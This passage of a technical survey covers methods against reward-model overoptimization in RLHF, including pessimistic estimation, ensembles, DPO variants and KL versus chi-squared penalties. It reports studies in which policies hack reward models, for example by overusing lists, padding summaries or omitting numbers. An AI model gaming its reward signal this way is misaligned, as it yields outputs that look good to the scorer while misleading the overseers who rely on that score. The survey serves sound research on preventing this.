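The equality holds only at that coefficient, and developers usually choose a smaller one, which lets the algorithm plan several improvements in a row. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 0.3, and another leads to a second choice, where a rare option has an estimated reward of 1 and the usual option gives none. If the old policy took the rare option 10% of the time, a one-step method values this path at 0.1 and prefers the certain 0.3. With a light enough penalty, repeated improvement values the path at 1 and chooses it. But if the rare option's true reward is only 0.2, repeated improvement gives up 0.3 to get 0.2.

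## Conservatism in the reward model

A bandit arm with one recorded reward has a noisy but finite average. RLHF uses comparisons instead of recorded rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that won its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always makes that win more probable. Sparse data can therefore cause much larger errors in a reward model than in a bandit.

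### Regularization and data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu et al.) gives an example with three responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, but only one between responses 1 and 3. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit places it infinitely far above response 1, and the trained policy moves to it. The same problem appears during training, when a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after a single pass over the data.

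Ordinary regularization keeps the scores finite. Suppose developers add to the total loss a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap between two scores. A single comparison then produces a gap of about 1.6 points, while a gap based on 1,000 comparisons barely changes. If response 3 won, it still ranks first, but at $\beta=1$ its odds against response 1 rise by a factor of only about 5.

Data smoothing changes the labels instead. After each pass over the data, it moves every label part of the way from the recorded result towards the reward model's current prediction. A pair with 1,000 comparisons strongly influences the model, which learns the observed win rate before the labels have moved far. A pair with one comparison has little influence, so its label drifts towards the model's initial prediction of 50% before the model has learned much from it.

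Smoothing is closer to shrinkage than to pessimism. If all scores start at zero and training takes plain gradient steps, the 1,000 comparisons move response 1 to about 0.5 and response 2 to about −0.5, while response 3 stays near zero. The optimizer then correctly picks response 1. But if the choice were only between responses 2 and 3, it would pick response 3, which is nearly untested.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

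Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended lower confidence bounds to comparison data. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ known features, usually taken from the last layer of a pretrained language model. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $z_iz_i^\top$. With high probability, the true $\theta$ satisfies

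$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le k^2,$$

where $k$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ comparisons and failure probability $\delta$.

The pessimistic method evaluates each policy under the least favorable $\theta$ in this region. Let $v$ be the policy's average features minus those of a fixed baseline, which the formula needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The worst-case value is

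$$\hat\theta^\top v-k\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

For example, suppose one feature measures accuracy and another measures the use of bullet points. Every compared pair differs by one unit in accuracy, but only one pair in a hundred differs in bullet points, also by one unit, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The deduction is then $k$ for an extra unit of accuracy and $10k$ for an extra unit of bullet points.

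Zhu and colleagues prove that for every $n$ above 1 there is a problem in which the policy that maximizes the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. Under the same coverage condition, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks at the same rate as $k$. Maximum likelihood estimates the well-covered combinations of features accurately, but the optimizer can favor poorly covered ones.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is linear in fixed features. But developers often train the features too, and the network may assign almost the same features to a repetitive answer as to a good one. The deduction would then be small, even if any human reader could tell the two answers apart.

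### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble needs no formula for uncertainty. Developers train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign that the score is unreliable. The first systematic test for language models came from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

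- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judgment. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts and later scored the results. The learned reward models were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main runs, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

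The first test used best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores, taking the minimum, and applying a variance penalty all achieved gains of this size, so much of the benefit came from averaging rather than from caution. Caution still helped with noisy labels, where only the mean led to overoptimization.

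The researchers also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final score. In the runs with noisy labels, the cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single model at every coefficient tested, with the largest gains at small coefficients.

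The three rules are closely related. Hahami and colleagues show that their worst-case reward, $-\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, approaches the ensemble mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. The variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ matches it for normally distributed scores but not in general. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1:

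| $\beta$ | Worst-case reward | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

At $\beta=0.2$, the variance rule gives a score far below any ensemble member's score. The variance estimate is also poor when the ensemble is small. With five members and normally distributed scores, its relative error is about 71%.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

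If all the members give a bad response the same high score, the variance is zero and all three rules return that score. Member $i$'s error on a response can be written as $b+e_i$, where $b$ is common to all members and the $e_i$ are independent with standard deviation $s$. Averaging $k$ members reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to $s/\sqrt k$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Disagreement between members depends on $s$ and contains no information about $b$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy converges to the optimal policy for the true reward. If the models share a bias, it converges to the optimal policy for the biased average.

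Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of the error is shared. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they overestimated the quality of each other's choices.

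Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the minimum across models could reflect only differences in those constants. To make the scores comparable, the researchers also added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. When the largest learned reward models reranked summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% with an average single model. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores was the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, quality, as judged by the larger model, fell most often with single reward models and least often with the pretraining ensembles.

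Even these ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five cases where every member rewarded the same flaw. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data used a list format, but roughly 50% of the policy's responses did after training with the ensemble. When the policy was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

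These findings are less favorable than those of Coste and colleagues, partly because the experiments were designed differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model labeled the data and scored the results, so any systematic preference in the labels counted as true quality. Human preferences also contain weak patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and all the reward models in an ensemble can extrapolate them in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, and that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

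### Fitting the reward and the policy together

Some methods have no separate reward model, so conservatism has to be built into the training loss. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al.). Every policy $\pi$ that gives each response some probability is optimal, under a KL penalty, for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

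DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example with responses a, b and c, whose reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Response c is the worst, but the only comparison shows that people prefer a to b. Any policy that never gives b and sometimes gives a minimizes the loss, including one that gives c half the time.

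Even with larger datasets, a policy can minimize the DPO loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that never appeared in the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that some policies do this when each response appears in only one comparison and the policy can set every probability freely. The coefficient $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches these policies, but it doesn't rule them out.

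Liu and colleagues add pessimism by letting an adversary choose the reward. Let $L(r)$ be the usual loss on the comparisons, $\eta$ a weight, and "base" a distribution of responses that the data cover well. Their objective is essentially

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{L(r)+\eta\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The adversary chooses a reward that makes the policy score poorly compared with the base responses, but a reward that contradicts the comparisons increases $L(r)$. The adversary can therefore lower the rewards of responses that the data barely constrain while barely increasing $L(r)$.

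Solving this directly would be difficult for a language model. If we may swap the maximum and the minimum, however, the best policy $\pi_r$ for each reward $r$ has a closed form, and the expression in the inner parentheses becomes

$$\beta\log Z_r-\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right],$$

where $Z_r$ is the constant that normalizes $\pi_r$. Minimizing the right-hand side makes the base responses as probable as possible. This is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. The method therefore amounts to DPO plus a fine-tuning term, and for the base Liu and colleagues typically use the preferred responses in the dataset. In the example, the extra term rewards probability on a, so the best policy always gives a.

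The policy from the original max-min objective provably does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons. In experiments with two Zephyr chat models, adding the fine-tuning term to DPO improved scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two common tests of chat quality.

The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural-network rewards, like neural-network policies, generally do not form such a set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, constructed a case where the guarantee then fails. It has two prompts and two possible reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, of which $r_1$ is true. For one of the prompts, the rewards and reference probabilities with $n$ comparisons are:

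| Response | Reference probability | $r_1$ (true) | $r_2$ | Average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any $n$, there is at least a 6% chance that the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. Both rewards then fit the data equally well and have the same value in the swapped objective, so training may select $r_2$. At $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, the resulting policy gives $a_2$ about 60% of the time on this prompt and gets an average reward of 0.20, whereas always giving the well-covered $a_0$ would get 0.50.

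In the original order, the adversary responds to the policy. A policy that relied on $a_2$ would face $r_1$, and one that relied on $a_1$ would face $r_2$, so $a_0$ is the safe choice. After the swap, the adversary must choose one reward first, and the policy then maximizes it. A convex set would also contain the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The best policy for that average chooses $a_0$ 97% of the time and earns 0.50.

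A larger $\beta$ limits the loss on this prompt but prevents the policy from learning a small, real difference on the other one. Huang and colleagues prove that the total loss is still at least of order $1/\log n$, which shrinks far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The counterexample shows only that the fine-tuning term's guarantee requires an assumption that language models don't satisfy, not that the term is useless.

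Reward distillation brings back an explicit reward model. Fisch and colleagues use a squared-error loss to train the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. A regularized reward model gives finite targets, so a single comparison cannot push the implicit reward to infinity. If the unlabeled response pairs used for distillation are diverse enough, the method has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF.

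To allow for uncertainty, the method uses a set of plausible reward models and maximizes the worst-case improvement over the reference policy. This adds one more KL term to the loss. When the base is the reference policy, the right-hand side of the equation above equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for reward $r$. So once the maximization over policies and the minimization over rewards are swapped, the worst reward in the set is the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference in this KL divergence.

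In the earlier three-response example, the reward model gave the rare response C a score of 5 although its true reward was −1. Suppose a second model scores C correctly and agrees with the first on A and B. At $\beta=1$, the KL divergence is 0.66 for the first model and 0.13 for the second, so the method selects the second and the policy reaches a true value of 0.72. But if the second model gives C a score of 4, the method selects that score, and the true value is 0.33. Using the worst case protects the policy only if at least one model in the set gives the bad response a low score.

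In the experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and better when they were biased, especially in its pessimistic form. Huang and colleagues list this method among those whose guarantees depend on a convexity assumption.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of policies instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one small DPO-style adapter on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it, after a correction for each prompt. This is equivalent to taking the minimum of the members' implicit rewards and then optimizing it with a KL penalty.

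For example, ignoring the correction, suppose two members give three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.05, 0.40). The minimum for each response is 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. To sample from this policy exactly, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. It accepts 65% of draws here, and fewer when the members disagree more. A faster version applies a similar rule to each token, the unit of text that a language model generates.

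On AlpacaEval 2, the token-level version of PEPO trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat that starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO plus fine-tuning. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best training epoch. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose at first and then fell, while PEPO's leveled off.

PEPO's guarantee requires only good coverage of the policy it competes with, and developers don't have to know which distribution produced the responses. However, Barla and colleagues prove it only for a finite table of prompts and responses. Even with 10 prompts, 10 responses and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires 35 ensemble members, whereas the experiments used two or three. Adding members also leaves less data for each, which lowered performance for two of the models. And because PEPO produces a sampling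 procedure rather than a single trained model, developers cannot easily use it as an intermediate training step.

### Uncertainty where the optimizer goes

All methods that lower uncertain rewards have the same requirement. Suppose the developers deduct $u(y)$ from the learned reward and train a policy $\pi$. The lowered reward does not overstate the policy's true value as long as

$$\mathbb E_\pi[u]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r],$$

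where $r$ is the true reward. The average is over the responses of the trained policy, so the uncertainty estimate has to be high where the optimizer goes, and accuracy on the comparison data is not enough.

Recent work offers several ways to estimate the uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes reward models that output a distribution of scores from Bayesian reward models, which keep a distribution over their weights. An output distribution can be wide when annotators disagree about a familiar kind of response and narrow for a strange response that nobody has rated. Bayesian models aim to capture the uncertainty that comes from missing data. A Bayesian last layer does this with little compute, but like pessimistic maximum likelihood, it detects a novel response only if the model's features distinguish it from familiar ones.

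Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary comparison labels harm calibration because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. They suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training on it. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates existing designs in a common framework to test how architecture and training settings affect the quality of the estimates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how unreliable each score is and adjusts the weight of rewards in GRPO accordingly. It reports less reward hacking and better responses than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. However, the usual conformal guarantee applies to cases that resemble the calibration data, and a policy's responses resemble that data less and less as it trains. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines model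 uncertainty with annotator disagreement and reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but in a simple grid world rather than with language models.

Adversarial training corrects the scores themselves, so it can remove errors that every member of an ensemble shares. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find responses that fool the reward model, then adds them to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and led to better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, each at two KL coefficients. The policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy, and a language model judge preferred their responses. Increasing adversarial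 training beyond a medium level did not significantly increase the judge's preference.

Known flaws can also be repaired more directly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good response and a hacked one, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and found severe failures on some patterns. A typical reward model computes its score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the response and $w$ is a vector of weights. *HARVE* uses a small set of good and hacked pairs to find the directions in $h$ associated with hacking, then removes the part of $w$ that lies along them. This made the models more robust without retraining and preserved their general performance. Both this repair and adversarial training depend on finding the relevant flaws first, and a new policy may exploit others. This is one reason to train the reward model against its own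 optimizer, as a method called PET does.

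## Constraints on the policy: KL and chi-squared penalties

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. This protects against errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and it doesn't require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

The constraint limits real improvements as much as exploits. It also does little about errors on common responses, because the policy can favor those responses without moving far from the reference policy.

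The penalty for moving away from the reference policy depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times and the new policy gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), less than the 0.13 nats for raising a response from 50% to 75%. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1$, is 100 for the first change and 0.25 for the second.

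### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, a design Coste and colleagues later adopted. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the learned scores with either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO.

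Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, they used the formula $\mathrm{KL}=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

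These formulas are empirical fits, and the second fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

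Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. When they varied its coefficient, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller KL, much like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the learned reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. They warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, and for reasons they could not explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

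Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the curves mainly to responses unlike the training data, such as answers that keep getting longer after length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula gives the expected true reward, which rises steadily with the learned reward. The forecast is then too high, but more optimization still increases the expected true reward.

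### How much divergence the data support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The true rewards of all possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

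$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ appears because a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best it picks the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, as in the optimizer's curse.

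The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. The theorem shows that divergence beyond this budget cannot help, but it does not show that the extra divergence does harm. The learned reward in the proof is a posterior mean, which on average does not overestimate the reward of the policy optimized against it.

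In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. Peak gold reward clearly grows slowly with $M$. The exact formula is less certain, but tests on the two larger models favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy, so they have yet to test the rule on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

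### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ depends on the normal distribution, whose extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can do when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential function of $t$.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average learned reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the reference policy below any chosen positive number. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the new policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the gain in true reward shrinks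 to zero.

The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average reward, however high the threshold. If $\bar F(t)$ is their probability under the reference policy, the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac ct\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}.$$

For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1, and let $c=10$:

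| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

If the tail were exponential, with $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the same changes in probability would cost about 10 nats at every threshold.

With a heavy tail, the penalized objective has no maximum for any $\beta$. But the theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Training would still have to find them, and in the first row the relevant responses occur once in a billion samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL would grow during training, in which case true quality might improve too. A bounded reward function removes the problem. Any reward model with a limited input length is technically bounded, so the theorem matters in practice only if the model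 gives extremely high scores to some responses.

With light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, a KL penalty is enough. Let the learned reward be $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error, both with tails as thin as a normal distribution's. The best KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because the two factors are independent, $V$ has the same distribution under this policy as it would have if the reward model were perfect. A smaller $\beta$ always raises the average true reward, without limit if $V$ has no upper bound. If $V$ and $X$ are normal with standard deviations 1 and $s$, the true gain at a KL of $K$ is $\sqrt{2K/(1+s^2)}$. The error uses up some of the KL budget, which shrinks the gain but never makes it negative.

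The error's independence from true reward $V$ matters as much as its tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, $V$ is standard normal and the error is zero except when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But if the optimizer accepts only responses whose learned reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them are mediocre and have large errors. As the threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1 (the paper says 0), although much better responses exist.

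Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One was based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and the other was Starling (7 billion). The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only 0.02. Best-of-$n$ sampling would reach that KL at about 1.7 million samples.

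These results suggest that the errors have light tails, though the search was far from exhaustive and newer reward models may differ. Heavy tails are therefore not the obvious explanation for Gao and colleagues' falling curves. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, because people may dislike the responses that exploit a reward model.

### Why a chi-squared penalty fits better

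The chi-squared divergence directly limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ be the error on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root mean square under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

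Errors proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reach this bound, so it is the exact worst case for a given $\varepsilon$. The bound holds whatever causes the errors, including noise, misspecification and shared flaws.

If developers deduct $c\,\chi^2$ from the learned value, the result therefore exceeds the true value by at most $c+\varepsilon^2/(4c)$, however far the policy has moved. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. Suppose a reward model's only error is an extra 100 points for a one-in-a-million response, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If a policy always gives this response, the KL penalty is $13.8\beta$ and the chi-squared penalty is about a million times $c$.

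The two penalties also change the policy in different ways. With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\max\{0,\;\hat r(y)-\lambda\}}{2c},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the earlier three-response example, the rare response C had a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −1:

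| Penalty | A | B | C | True value | Value if C's score were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=1$ | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 2.64 |
| KL, $\beta=3.5$ | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Chi-squared, $c=0.27$ | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.37 |

The last two rows use the coefficient that gives each penalty its highest true value. The chi-squared penalty does better because it lets the policy move from A to B, both of which are common, while limiting C. If C really were worth 5, however, a weak KL penalty would gain almost twice as much, as the last column shows.

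The bound has limits. Developers cannot measure $\varepsilon$, because they observe people's choices, not the true rewards. The prompts can also change. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* splits the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ into one part for the policy and one for the prompts, and a policy constraint can reduce only the first. If legal questions made up 1% of the labeled prompts but 20% of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts would be about 2.2, so the worst-case error would more than double even if the policy never changed.

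### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turned the chi-squared penalty into a small modification of DPO, called $\chi$PO. DPO represents the reward by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their method instead uses

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

and clips the differences in this quantity between compared responses. The ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, as it did for A above, and the policy then no longer reveals that response's reward. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and any positive weight on it gives the same theoretical guarantee.

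Huang and colleagues prove that this method competes with every policy the data cover well. Let $C_\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, an averaged version of the coverage coefficient. Up to constants, the regret against any comparator $\pi$ is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}+\beta\,C_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. The middle term is the price of caution, which grows with $\beta$. The last is the remaining overoptimization, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_\pi}$ makes the whole bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. Developers who do not know $C_\pi$ can set $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the bound then grows with $C_\pi$ instead of its square root. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy it might choose.

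In their four-response counterexample, the KL-penalized policy earns only 0.20 because it relies on the untested response $a_2$. With the mixed chi-squared penalty and the same settings, the policy gives the well-covered $a_0$ about 93% of the time and $a_2$ only 3%. It earns 0.47, close to the 0.50 it would earn by always giving $a_0$. Even with $\beta$ tuned for this prompt, the KL-penalized policy earns only about 0.42.

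The guarantee assumes that the class of policies contains the best regularized policy and that rewards are bounded. Its constant grows like $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for $R=5$. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a comparable guarantee when human preferences need not follow a single score.

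They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

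At their best settings, $\chi$PO and DPO differ by less than the statistical error. But $\chi$PO loses much less performance when $\beta$ is too small or training runs too long. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO fell by 18 points between one and four passes, while $\chi$PO fell by 8.5. Part of this advantage arises because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO.

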